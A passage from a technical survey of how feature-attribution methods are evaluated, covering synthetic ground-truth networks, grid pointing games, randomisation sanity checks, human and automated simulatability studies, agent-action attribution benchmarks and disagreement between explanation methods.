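A planted feature can have several parts, and a network may use only some of them. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on two images, one per class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a second rectangle near an edge, and the other image had circles in similar places. The network classified both images correctly. When Zhang and colleagues split the images, it was still 100% accurate on the edge shapes but only 50% accurate on the central ones. An attribution that ignored the central shapes would therefore have been right, although they were part of the planted answer. This is an extreme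 case because there were only two training images, but the same could happen with larger datasets.

Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the weights themselves. Their main network receives an image with patches of several colours on a plain background and reports which colour covers the most pixels. It recognises a whole number $N$ with two steps built from ReLU units:

$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - i - 1)\big), \qquad I_N(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(I_{>N-1}(x) - I_{>N}(x)\big)$$

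For $N = 5$, an input of 5 is above 4 but not above 5, which gives $1 - 0 = 1$. An input of 6 gives $1 - 1 = 0$, and an input of 4 gives $0 - 0 = 0$. The network applies such detectors to each pixel's red, green and blue values and subtracts 2 from the sum of their outputs, so a final ReLU outputs 1 only if all three values match. Further layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in a patch contributes equally, and background pixels contribute nothing. The softmax at the end makes pixels of rival colours count against the target colour, so the correct signs of the attributions are also known.

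The known answer $g_i$ is 1 for a relevant pixel and 0 for any other. After scaling the attributions to lie between −1 and 1, Zhang and colleagues compute

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |a_i|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i |a_i g_i|}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

Precision is the same quantity as Attr%. Recall falls when a method misses relevant pixels. If the first two of four pixels are relevant, the attributions (1, 0, 0, 0) have a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.5. The final score, $F_1$, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, so it is 0.67 here. A method passes if it scores at least 0.5.

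Whether a method passed often depended on its settings. Integrated gradients and occlusion passed when the reference input was the true background colour, a dark grey (20, 20, 20), and failed when it was black. LIME groups pixels into segments before it switches them off, and it passed with two segmentation algorithms but failed with a third. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign, so it passed only when the signs were ignored. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues considered only positive contributions and blurred the correct answer to match its coarse maps.

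They also used the network to check removal tests by ranking attribution methods with each test and comparing the rankings with the ranking based on the known answer. They did this with two versions of the network, one that ignores unfamiliar colours and one that reacts to them unpredictably.

| Removal test | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable reaction |
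|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-N (removes random sets of N pixels) | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This supports the main objection to removal tests, that unfamiliar inputs distort them. But insertion and deletion were imperfect guides even without that problem.

### Cutting part of the input off

The Grid Pointing Game, or GridPG, uses ordinary trained networks. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, describe it and propose a stricter version. GridPG joins four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and explains the score for one of the classes. Each photograph is one that the network classifies with at least 99% confidence on its own. The score for cell $i$ is its share of the positive attributions $A^+$:

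$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in \text{cell } i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1, and one spread evenly over the grid scores 0.25. However, the network takes the whole grid as input. If two cells show different breeds of dog, features of the second dog may raise the network's score for the first breed. An attribution that reflects this would be faithful but lose points.

The stricter version, DiFull, processes each photograph separately and gives each its own classifier. The other three cells then can't affect a photograph's score, so any attribution to them must be wrong. Rao and colleagues also repeat the top-left photograph's class in the bottom-right cell, to catch methods that mark anything resembling the class whether or not the network used it.

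Grad-CAM makes this mistake because it averages the gradient over all positions before multiplying it by the activations. Suppose a layer has one activation per cell, and the activations are (3, 0, 0, 3), with a 3 for each of the two dogs. Only the first cell affects the score, so the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0). Its average is 0.25, which gives a map of (0.75, 0, 0, 0.75). Half the credit therefore goes to the second dog's photograph, which had no influence on the score. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position gives the correct map, (3, 0, 0, 0).

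Rao and colleagues computed 2,000 attributions per method for each test. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) extended the study to seven networks. At the pixel level, gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients did poorly on GridPG, with positive attributions almost as common outside the right cell as inside it. The same methods were nearly perfect on DiFull, but this is a modest result because the gradient for a disconnected cell is zero by construction. RISE confined its maps to the right cell for only about half of the images.

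Part of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage on GridPG came from explaining only the last part of the network. Integrated gradients and gradient times input did about as well when Rao and colleagues applied them to the same late layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation did best overall, but its results depended strongly on how much extra weight it gave to positive contributions.

Blurring the integrated-gradients maps also raised their GridPG scores. In the original study, the best blurred maps beat Grad-CAM, but the blur was 257 pixels wide and each grid cell was only 224. Such a map may identify the right photograph, but it can hardly show which part of the photograph mattered. Neither grid test would penalise this, or even a map that marked the sky instead of the bird, because, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, the correct attributions inside the target cell are unknown.

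### Reading contributions off a formula

A white-box check uses a model simple enough for its contributions to be known exactly. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, use models that are sums of separate terms, each of which depends on a small set of features $D_j$:

$$F(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_{D_j})$$

The value of each term is the exact combined contribution of its features. When a term contains several features, the check compares the sum of their attributions with the term's value, so it doesn't have to decide how to split credit among them.

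In the toy network, temperature and vibration act through $h_1$ and together contribute 4 to the failing machine's score, while oil pressure contributes −2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both match these sums exactly, although they divide the 4 differently. Gradient times input wrongly gives 6 and −2. But the vector (0, 4, −2) would also pass, even though it gives temperature no credit. If the terms link all the features, only one sum remains and the check tests only completeness. Carmichael and Scheirer required more than one group of features for the models they trained.

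They tested five methods on 2,000 randomly generated formulas and on models trained with real data. Some of these models add up smooth curves, and others add up small neural networks. PDP estimates a feature's effect by averaging the model's output over the data while holding that feature fixed, and SHAPR is a version of SHAP for correlated features. The table shows the average cosine distance between each method's explanations and the true contributions, where 0 is perfect.

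| Data and type of model | PDP | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, curves | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| House prices, networks | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| Reoffending, curves | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| Reoffending, networks | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| Credit risk, curves | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
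| Credit risk, networks | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
| Handwritten digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP scores best throughout, but the scoring method makes this almost inevitable. For a sum of terms, exact SHAP values equal each term's value minus its average, and Carmichael and Scheirer add the true average back before comparing. SHAP's remaining error is therefore mostly sampling error. LIME is at a disadvantage because the check multiplies its coefficients by the feature values. For $F = x^2$ at $x = 3$, the true contribution is 9, but a perfect local linear fit has a slope of 6, so LIME's contribution is computed as $6 \times 3 = 18$. SHAPR can give credit to features that the model doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does. This reflects a different definition of credit and is not necessarily a mistake.

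The results on the random formulas are more informative about SHAP. Its errors, like those of the other methods, grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions, but SHAP stayed closest to the truth. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder formulas, which is the only reason it seemed to improve with more features in some comparisons.

### Replacing the trained weights

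The model-randomisation check tests only whether attributions change when the model does, so it can be used without knowing the correct attribution. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the attributions with the originals at each stage. They also randomised each layer separately, leaving the others trained. An attribution that stays the same cannot depend on what the network has learned.

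Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed when the model's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, and from its combination with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. Appearance is therefore a poor basis for judging attributions, because a map that outlines a bird may only reflect the edges in the photograph.

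The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the maps kept their signs. With absolute values, the maps still resembled the originals after randomisation, but with signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost at once. Large input values can dominate the absolute map even when the weights are random. For example, a linear model with weights (1, 1, 1) and input (0, 1, 4) has a gradient times input of (0, 1, 4). Random weights of (−0.5, 1.2, −0.8) change this to (0, 1.2, −3.2). The rank correlation between the two maps is 1 with absolute values and −0.5 with signs.

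Later work questioned whether failing the check always means that a method ignores the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images combined several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to randomisation, but that results depend on how the random weights are drawn.

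Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the check can also reward bad attributions. One common measure of similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of matching patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the similarity. Pure noise therefore gets close to the best possible score.

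A faithful attribution, by contrast, may rightly stay similar when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers filter out a patch of grass, the patch remains irrelevant whatever the upper layers do. Strongly active units also tend to keep their influence. Suppose two groups contain equally many units, and those in one group are ten times as active. If random weights give the more active group a positive contribution, the other group has only about a 3% chance of contributing more. Where skip connections carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising that layer may barely affect the output.

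Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beat plain gradients and integrated gradients on a removal test that used blurred patches, although it failed the randomisation check. This result doesn't show that guided backpropagation is reliable, because it did worse than a random ranking when Hooker and colleagues retrained networks after removal. Binder and colleagues' better-supported conclusion is that randomisation should be used only as a pass-or-fail check. Among methods that pass, a larger change under randomisation isn't evidence of a better explanation.

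Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, proposed two changes to the check. The first uses sampling to reduce the effect of noise. The second randomises the whole network and measures how much more complex the explanation becomes, instead of comparing the two maps directly. This should catch explanations that are pure noise, because their complexity can hardly increase. Hedström et al. report that both changes make the check more reliable, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) again presents them as remedies for the check's known problems.

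The original version of the randomisation test is still used. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its maps before and after randomisation and took this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses. That conclusion goes too far, because noise would also have produced low similarity.

The check is also a useful control for the clustering test. A researcher can compute attributions from the randomised network, cluster them, and compare the clusters with the original network's predicted labels. Agreement well above chance would have to come from the inputs or the network's structure, because the random weights contain nothing learned.

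### From artificial models to natural ones

These tests are worth taking seriously mainly because failures are informative. Developers usually present attribution methods as suitable for any network of a given kind, so one network on which a method fails is enough for Zhang and colleagues to refute that claim. Carmichael and Scheirer add that a method that can't explain a simple sum is unlikely to explain a network with far more interactions.

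One reply is that an artificial model can be hard to explain in ways that trained models are not. The colour detectors in AttributionLab respond to one exact shade and ignore shades close to it, which few trained networks would do. A method that fails there might still work well on a photograph classifier. Zhang and colleagues accept that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one. They show similar-looking problems on a standard photograph classifier, such as integrated gradients highlighting different objects when the reference input changes, but nobody knows the correct attributions for those images.

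Zhou and colleagues' planted features are also artificial, but people have found similar clues in widely used datasets, such as the source tag on horse photographs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run before explaining the real model, in which developers train a model that must rely on a known feature and check that their attribution method finds it. This is the most convincing way to connect tests on artificial features with the real analysis, because both can use the same architecture, data and attribution settings. Whether people can use the attributions to discover that a model relies on such a clue is a separate question.

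Success on one test carries over less well to others. Grad-CAM passed the randomisation check and part of AttributionLab but assigned importance to the wrong photograph in DiFull. Integrated gradients did almost perfectly on DiFull but failed AttributionLab when it used a black reference input. Each test detects particular errors, so a pass rules out only those, and only for models like the one tested.

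### Actions of language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps, such as reading a policy, asking the user a question and calling a booking system. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides the history of these steps into components, each a single observation or action, and attributes a later action to them, so the components serve as input features. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) provides a benchmark for such attributions, with detailed annotations.

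*Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that one action can have several correct sources. If an agent cancels a flight, the decision may come from the airline's policy, but the reservation number comes from the user. The paper's benchmark, A³Bench, therefore attaches a question to each action. It has 1,396 questions about which policy an action rested on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to the action, or what caused unsafe behaviour. A language model proposed the correct source for each question, and people checked its proposals.

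Liu and colleagues' own method uses three small language models without access to the agent's internals. It describes the agent's action and an alternative without the part in question, then measures how sensitive each small model's preference between the two is to each step in the history. It favours steps whose wording is related to the question. If the three models produce different most likely sources, a fourth chooses among their top candidates. The table shows how often the method found the annotated source on 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which read the history and answered directly, did best of the larger models they compared, though stronger models have appeared since.

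| Question about | Liu and colleagues' method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind an action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Cause of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The task in Who&When, a separate benchmark, is to find the step that made a group of agents fail. Liu and colleagues report that their method was 23.8% accurate on automatically generated examples, 7.2 percentage points above the best earlier method. But random guessing scored 19.1% on these examples, better than all the earlier methods, so the gain over chance was only 4.7 points. On hand-built examples, their method scored 15.5%, compared with 8.8% for the best earlier method and 4.2% for guessing.

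The annotated sources are less certain than a planted watermark. Two reviewers agreed on 97.2% of the 109 A³Bench cases they both checked. But at least one reviewer questioned the source in 17.6% of all cases, usually because another source was also plausible. Liu and colleagues say the annotations describe the visible history, not the computation inside the agent.

This matters most when the same information appears more than once. In one case, an agent found a postcode at step 12, used it in an order at step 17, and later used it to update an address. The annotation names step 12 as the source, so the method lost the point for choosing step 17. But the agent may well have copied the postcode from step 17, in which case the method's answer would be the faithful one. In almost three quarters of its errors about where a value came from, the method chose a later mention like this.

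An experiment with different small models supports the same conclusion. Some were worse than the agent's own model at reproducing the agent's actions but better at finding the annotated sources. A³Bench therefore measures how well a method reconstructs an audit trail that people would accept. A test of faithfulness would need histories that leave only one possible source, such as a history in which a random reservation number appears in a single message.

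## Testing whether the explanation helps someone predict or debug the model

An attribution can be faithful to the model but useless to its reader, for example because the heat map is too intricate to follow. Researchers can test for usefulness by checking whether people understand the model better with the explanations than without them. The usual measure is simulatability, which is how well a person, or a simple program standing in for one, can predict the model's output. An explanation is useful in this sense if it makes those predictions more accurate.

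If the oil pressure in the toy network's failing machine rose from 2 to 4, the scores would become 1 for "failing" and 4 for "sound", so the network would predict that the machine is sound. The engineer who believes that high oil pressure wrecks seals would expect the network to predict failure even more confidently. An engineer who had seen the Shapley value of −2 for oil pressure would have a better chance of predicting the new output correctly.

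### Training, testing and the comparison group

A careful version of the test for image classifiers comes from Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In the training phase, participants study images together with the model's predictions, and some participants also see explanations. In the test phase, everyone predicts the model's output for new images, and nobody sees explanations. The score is

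$$\text{utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with explanations}}{\text{accuracy after training without explanations}}$$

The comparison group is necessary because people can learn a lot from the predictions alone. Colin and colleagues added a second comparison group, whose maps marked the eye-catching parts of each image without using the model, to test whether any overlay makes people pay more attention. Each person was in only one group. In an earlier study, the same people had seen the same inputs first without explanations and then with them, so practice could have caused some of the improvement.

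Withholding explanations in the test phase prevents them from leaking the model's predictions. If participants could see them, a method that merely encoded the predicted class would let participants answer perfectly, just as it can get a perfect clustering score. Showing explanations only during training removes this advantage, because participants already know the predictions then.

People can also predict an accurate model's output just by recognising what is in the picture. Colin and colleagues therefore chose images for the two animal tasks so that the model was wrong on half of them. Someone who always named the animal in the picture would predict the model's output correctly only 50% of the time.

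### Where heat maps helped people

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online for three experiments and analyzed results from the 723 who passed their checks, about 30 per group. Each person went through three rounds of five training images and seven test images. In the first task, the model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, a standard classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

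| Group | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation (accuracy) | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Maps made without the model (utility) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient (utility) | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input (utility) | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients (utility) | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad (utility) | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (utility) | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
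| Grad-CAM (utility) | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped with huskies and wolves by a statistically significant amount. Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62% to 82%. For leaves, the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly. No method helped with the foxes. The maps made without the model lowered accuracy only slightly in two tasks and raised it slightly in the third, though Colin and colleagues conclude from them that a wrong explanation is worse than none.

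They then looked for why the maps failed on foxes. Neither deletion scores nor the complexity of the maps explained it, and across the tasks better deletion scores went with slightly lower usefulness, if anything. The best predictor of usefulness was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. A map can show that the model used the ears, but not whether it responded to their shape, size or colour. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks it is hard to separate from others. For example, the husky model followed one simple rule that people could learn from 15 images, and there may be no such rule behind the fox errors.

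The groups were also too small to detect modest benefits. With 30 people per group giving 21 answers each, and an accuracy of about 60%, the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points from chance alone. Differences in ability between people widen that margin. A method that raised accuracy on foxes from 60% to 63% would probably have gone unnoticed.

Money was less of an obstacle. Testing one method on one task cost about 50 dollars, since participants needed only five to eight minutes. A study with doctors would cost far more, and results from the general public may not apply to doctors. Colin and colleagues note that the best explanation for a novice might not be the best for an expert.

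The dependence on the task is the more serious limitation, because the gradient was among the least useful methods for huskies and among the most useful for leaves. A user study therefore supports a choice of method mainly for tasks like the one it tested. A major advantage of user studies is that they don't require a definition of credit. If people predict the model better on new images, the explanations must have given them usable information about it. A null result is much harder to interpret, because the attributions may be correct but shown in an unhelpful form. Even a clear benefit doesn't mean every map is accurate, since maps that point roughly towards the snow would be enough to reveal the husky model's rule.

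### Finding planted faults

Explanations can help people debug a model as well as predict its outputs. Researchers can test this by planting a fault and checking whether a tool reveals it. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 faults in an image classifier by altering a small share of its training data, as described in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. For example, a smiley-face patch made the network classify almost any picture as a bullfrog, and it often classified pictures containing a fork as cicadas.

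In a part of the benchmark that involved no people, they tested 16 attribution methods on the faults triggered by patches. Using two networks and 100 images containing a patch, they computed the correlation between each attribution map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. They compared the results with those of an edge detector that does not use the model. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradients, LIME, sampled Shapley values and two other methods that alter the input did modestly better than it on average, and the rest did not.

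This is a poor result, considering that the trigger was visible in the images the methods were given. But a map with a low correlation can still be useful for debugging. The patch covers about 8% of the image. A map that gave all its attribution to one twentieth of the patch's pixels would have a correlation of only 0.21, but it would still show an engineer where to look. It could also be faithful, if the network recognises the smiley face by its eyes.

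The benchmark did use people to test nine tools of another kind, which generate images that trigger the fault instead of explaining existing ones. A thousand participants, 100 for each tool and 100 for all the tools combined, looked at the generated images and picked the trigger from eight options. They chose correctly 47% of the time with the best single tool and 49% with all nine, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Casper and colleagues conclude that these tools achieve more than attribution methods with less information, since they don't need images containing the trigger. That may be true, but the two kinds of tool were scored too differently to compare the results directly. Showing people the attribution maps and asking them the same question would allow a direct comparison.

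Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the participants with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the right answer was 21% or lower for every tool, so they recommend human trials until automated ones improve.

### Predicting the output from the features marked important

A simpler stand-in for a person is a program that sees only the top-ranked features and tries to recover the model's prediction. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose such a test for tables of data and call it AXE. For each data point, it works as follows:

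1. Take the $n$ features with the largest absolute attributions.
2. Find the $k$ data points that are closest on those features alone.
3. Predict the output that the model gives for most of these neighbours.
4. Check whether this matches the model's output for the original point.

The score is the share of matches. Averaging over all values of $n$ avoids having to choose one. The published algorithm doesn't exclude a point from its own neighbours, but it should, because otherwise every explanation would get a perfect score with $k = 1$.

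In one of the paper's examples, the data form four clouds centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2), and the model's output is 1 whenever $x_1$ is positive. For the point (2, 2), an explanation that ranks $x_1$ first leads to neighbours that all have output 1. An explanation that ranks $x_2$ first leads to neighbours from both upper clouds, only half of which have output 1. A removal test that shifts $x_1$ slightly would not distinguish the two explanations, because the output stays at 1 as long as $x_1$ is positive.

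Three principles guide the design. A test should not favour the same explanation for every data point (local contextualisation) or for every model (model relativism). It should also not depend on what the model does with unrealistic inputs (on-manifold evaluation). Removal tests violate the third principle, which matters because someone can manipulate how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs. In an existing attack, a model bases its decisions on race or gender for real data but switches to a harmless feature on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create, so their explanations hide the discrimination.

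Rawal and colleagues built ten such models from data on credit and crime. In all ten cases, AXE scored the explanation that named the protected feature above those that named the harmless ones. A removal test that altered the top feature did so in seven cases, and one that altered the remaining features did so in three. The first removal test met a stricter standard, scoring the protected feature above all the alternatives, in only four cases.

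AXE succeeded partly because a single feature determined every prediction in the task. AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. If a lender's model used postcodes, and postcodes closely tracked race, AXE would score an explanation that named race nearly the same as one that correctly named postcodes. It would also give nearly the same score to explanations that named either of the two redundant thermometers.

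The sequel, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026), presents the same procedure and results as a way to compare models that predict alike but may work differently. AXE is less suited to this because it uses nothing from the model except its predictions. If two models make identical predictions on the data, any given explanation gets the same score for both, even if one model uses race and the other uses postcodes.

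AXE can also reward encoding, where the choice of features gives away the label. Suppose a model predicts "failure" for 40 machines out of 100 and "sound" for the rest. All 100 have the same factory code, and an alarm light is on for the 40 predicted failures and for 30 of the others. Predicting the model's output from these two features is at most 70% accurate. But an attribution could credit the alarm light whenever the model predicts failure and the factory code whenever it doesn't. With $k = 69$, the neighbours of each predicted failure are the other machines whose alarm is on, and the model predicts failure for 39 of them. The neighbours of the remaining machines are arbitrary, because every machine has the same factory code, and "sound" almost always has the majority among them. AXE would therefore be close to 100%.

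### Detecting models that rely on a shortcut

The program that replaces the person can also be used to assess the model as a whole. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) measure how well a classifier can predict from an explanation whether the model relies on a shortcut.

They trained 100 networks to recognise shapes in images where one class came with an artefact (a small square, a stripe or noise) and 100 networks that did not rely on it. Explanations from 70 networks of each kind served to train the classifier. Its accuracy on explanations from the other 60 networks is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 50% means that it found no useful information. In theory, the loss of an ideal classifier, measured in bits, would be

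$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 when both kinds of network produce the same distribution of explanations to 1 when their explanations never overlap. Real classifiers were not accurate enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead. They compared integrated gradients with two other kinds of explanation: the training images that most influenced a prediction, and concepts read from the network's activations.

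| Images and artefact | Integrated gradients | Influential images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

The scores can be used to compare very different kinds of explanation, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation highlights the artefact. On 3dshapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even with heat maps of images that didn't contain the artefact or belong to the class it accompanied, although people can't see anything suspicious in these maps. When Cardozo and colleagues constructed ideal heat maps for a simpler task, the score on such images was about 50%, as expected if the shortcut plays no part in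 those predictions. The real heat maps must therefore have differed in some other way, perhaps because training with the artefact changed the features that the networks learned for every class.

The classifier also trained on dozens of networks with the same shortcut, an advantage that no user has. The score shows that the explanations contain information about a shortcut, but not that someone who doesn't know what to look for could find it. Rearranging the pixels of every heat map in the same way would preserve this information for a sufficiently flexible classifier but make the maps meaningless to people.

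### Adjusting for explanations that state the answer

Some tests let the predictor see the explanation of the very output it has to predict. The predictor can then do well simply because the explanation gives the answer away. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, propose a correction for explanations written in ordinary language. They train a language model to predict another model's output from the input and the explanation together, from the input alone, and from the explanation alone. If the explanation alone is enough, it counts as leaking. They compute the average gain from adding the explanation to the input separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and then average the two:

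$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}})$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. For these, the explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 60 to 80, a change in accuracy of 0.25. For the other 20, they lower the number from 12 to 10, a change of −0.10. The overall gain is 0.18, but the adjusted score is 0.075.

The adjustment reduces the effect of leakage but does not remove it. If the explanations contained the answer in 99 cases and were blank in one, and the input alone gave 72% accuracy, the adjusted score would still be about 0.14. The non-leaking group has the opposite bias, because it consists of cases where the explanation alone led to a wrong prediction. Reporting the two gains separately is therefore more informative than reporting their average.

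The adjustment would hardly work for many attributions. Because of completeness, a predictor can recover the output by adding up the SHAP values, so almost every explanation would count as leaking. Hase and colleagues don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, and they estimate that 85% to 97% of human explanations in their datasets leak. With attributions, withholding the explanations during the test is simpler, as Colin and colleagues did.

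To compare kinds of text highlighting, Sun instead shows the explanations to the predictor during the test. The predictor is a second network with the same design as the original, and the score is its accuracy with the highlights minus its accuracy without them. The choice of highlighted words can encode the prediction, though Sun argues that highlights can't leak the label because they contain only what is already in the text.

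### Language models in place of people

Large language models can perform the whole test without any training, which makes it easy to repeat. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them texts with another model's predictions and explanations, including LIME attributions, then had them predict that model's output on new texts without explanations. Adding the explanations to the examples slightly improved predictions for three of the four language models, but not for the fourth.

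The gains may have been small because the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. On several datasets, they agreed with the model being explained more than 70% of the time when given only the task description and the class names. That model was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the true label would have scored 50%, and the language models must also have reproduced at least 40% of its errors. The explanations seemed to make little difference. For texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and another with words such as "professor", yet both had an average score of 71.2%.

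Replacing the class names with "Class 1" and "Class 2" prevents this shortcut but creates another. An explanation that consisted only of the word "surgeon" for every text in one class beat all the real methods of its kind, because it revealed what the label stood for. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a control, using several language models, and choosing difficult tasks with many model errors. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning, so stronger ones may make better use of explanations.

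The form of an attribution can matter as much as the method. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, explained three models' answers to questions about a passage, then had GPT-5 mini predict each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Naming the most important sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, while naming the most important word changed it by at most about one point. When another language model rewrote the attributions more fluently, the gain was only about two points.

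The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, with gains of 18 to 24 points, but little of this was specific to the model being explained. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy at predicting the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, compared with 20.3 points for those models' own reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore came from help with the questions themselves. Hong and Roth's comparison would be a useful control for attributions, because if another model's explanation helps just as much, we learn little about the model under test from the gain.

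## What to do when the tests disagree

The tests so far measure different things, so a method can easily score best on a removal test and still fail to help people. But different methods also score best on different tests of the same property, and the explanations themselves often conflict.

### Conflicting explanations

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. Most counted it as a disagreement if the methods gave different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. All but one thought the raw numbers could not be compared across methods.

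From these answers they built six measures. Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement also requires the features to be in the same positions. For the toy network's failing machine, the two largest Shapley values belong to temperature and oil pressure, but the two largest gradient entries belong to temperature and vibration. Feature agreement at $k = 2$ is therefore only 1/2, although both vectors are exact. The gradient describes the effect of small changes to the readings, while Shapley values describe the effect of replacing them with the average, so a user who has decided which of these effects to ask about doesn't need to resolve the disagreement.

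Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tables, news texts and photographs. On a table with seven features, agreement on the top five was relatively high, but two random rankings would share 71% of their top five on average. On news texts, most pairs of methods placed the same word at fewer than 10% of the top 11 ranks. On photographs, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the features were large patches, whereas integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 over single pixels.

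A second study asked 25 people which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on. About a third of their reasons were about the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third were about the explanation matching their intuition, which is a judgement of plausibility. Of the 14 people who had seen such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb and five had no clear way to decide.

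### Conflicting test results

Quantitative tests are an alternative to judging explanations by intuition. In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) ran several of these tests on eight methods for explaining the same image classifier. The last column gives the pointing game result, which is the share of images where the highest-scoring pixel lies inside a box around the object.

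| Method | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) | ROAD (low is good) | Pointing game (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaSISE | 0.635 | 0.129 | 0.166 | 92.8% |
| RISE | 0.642 | 0.134 | 0.170 | 91.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.616 | 0.169 | 0.201 | 86.3% |
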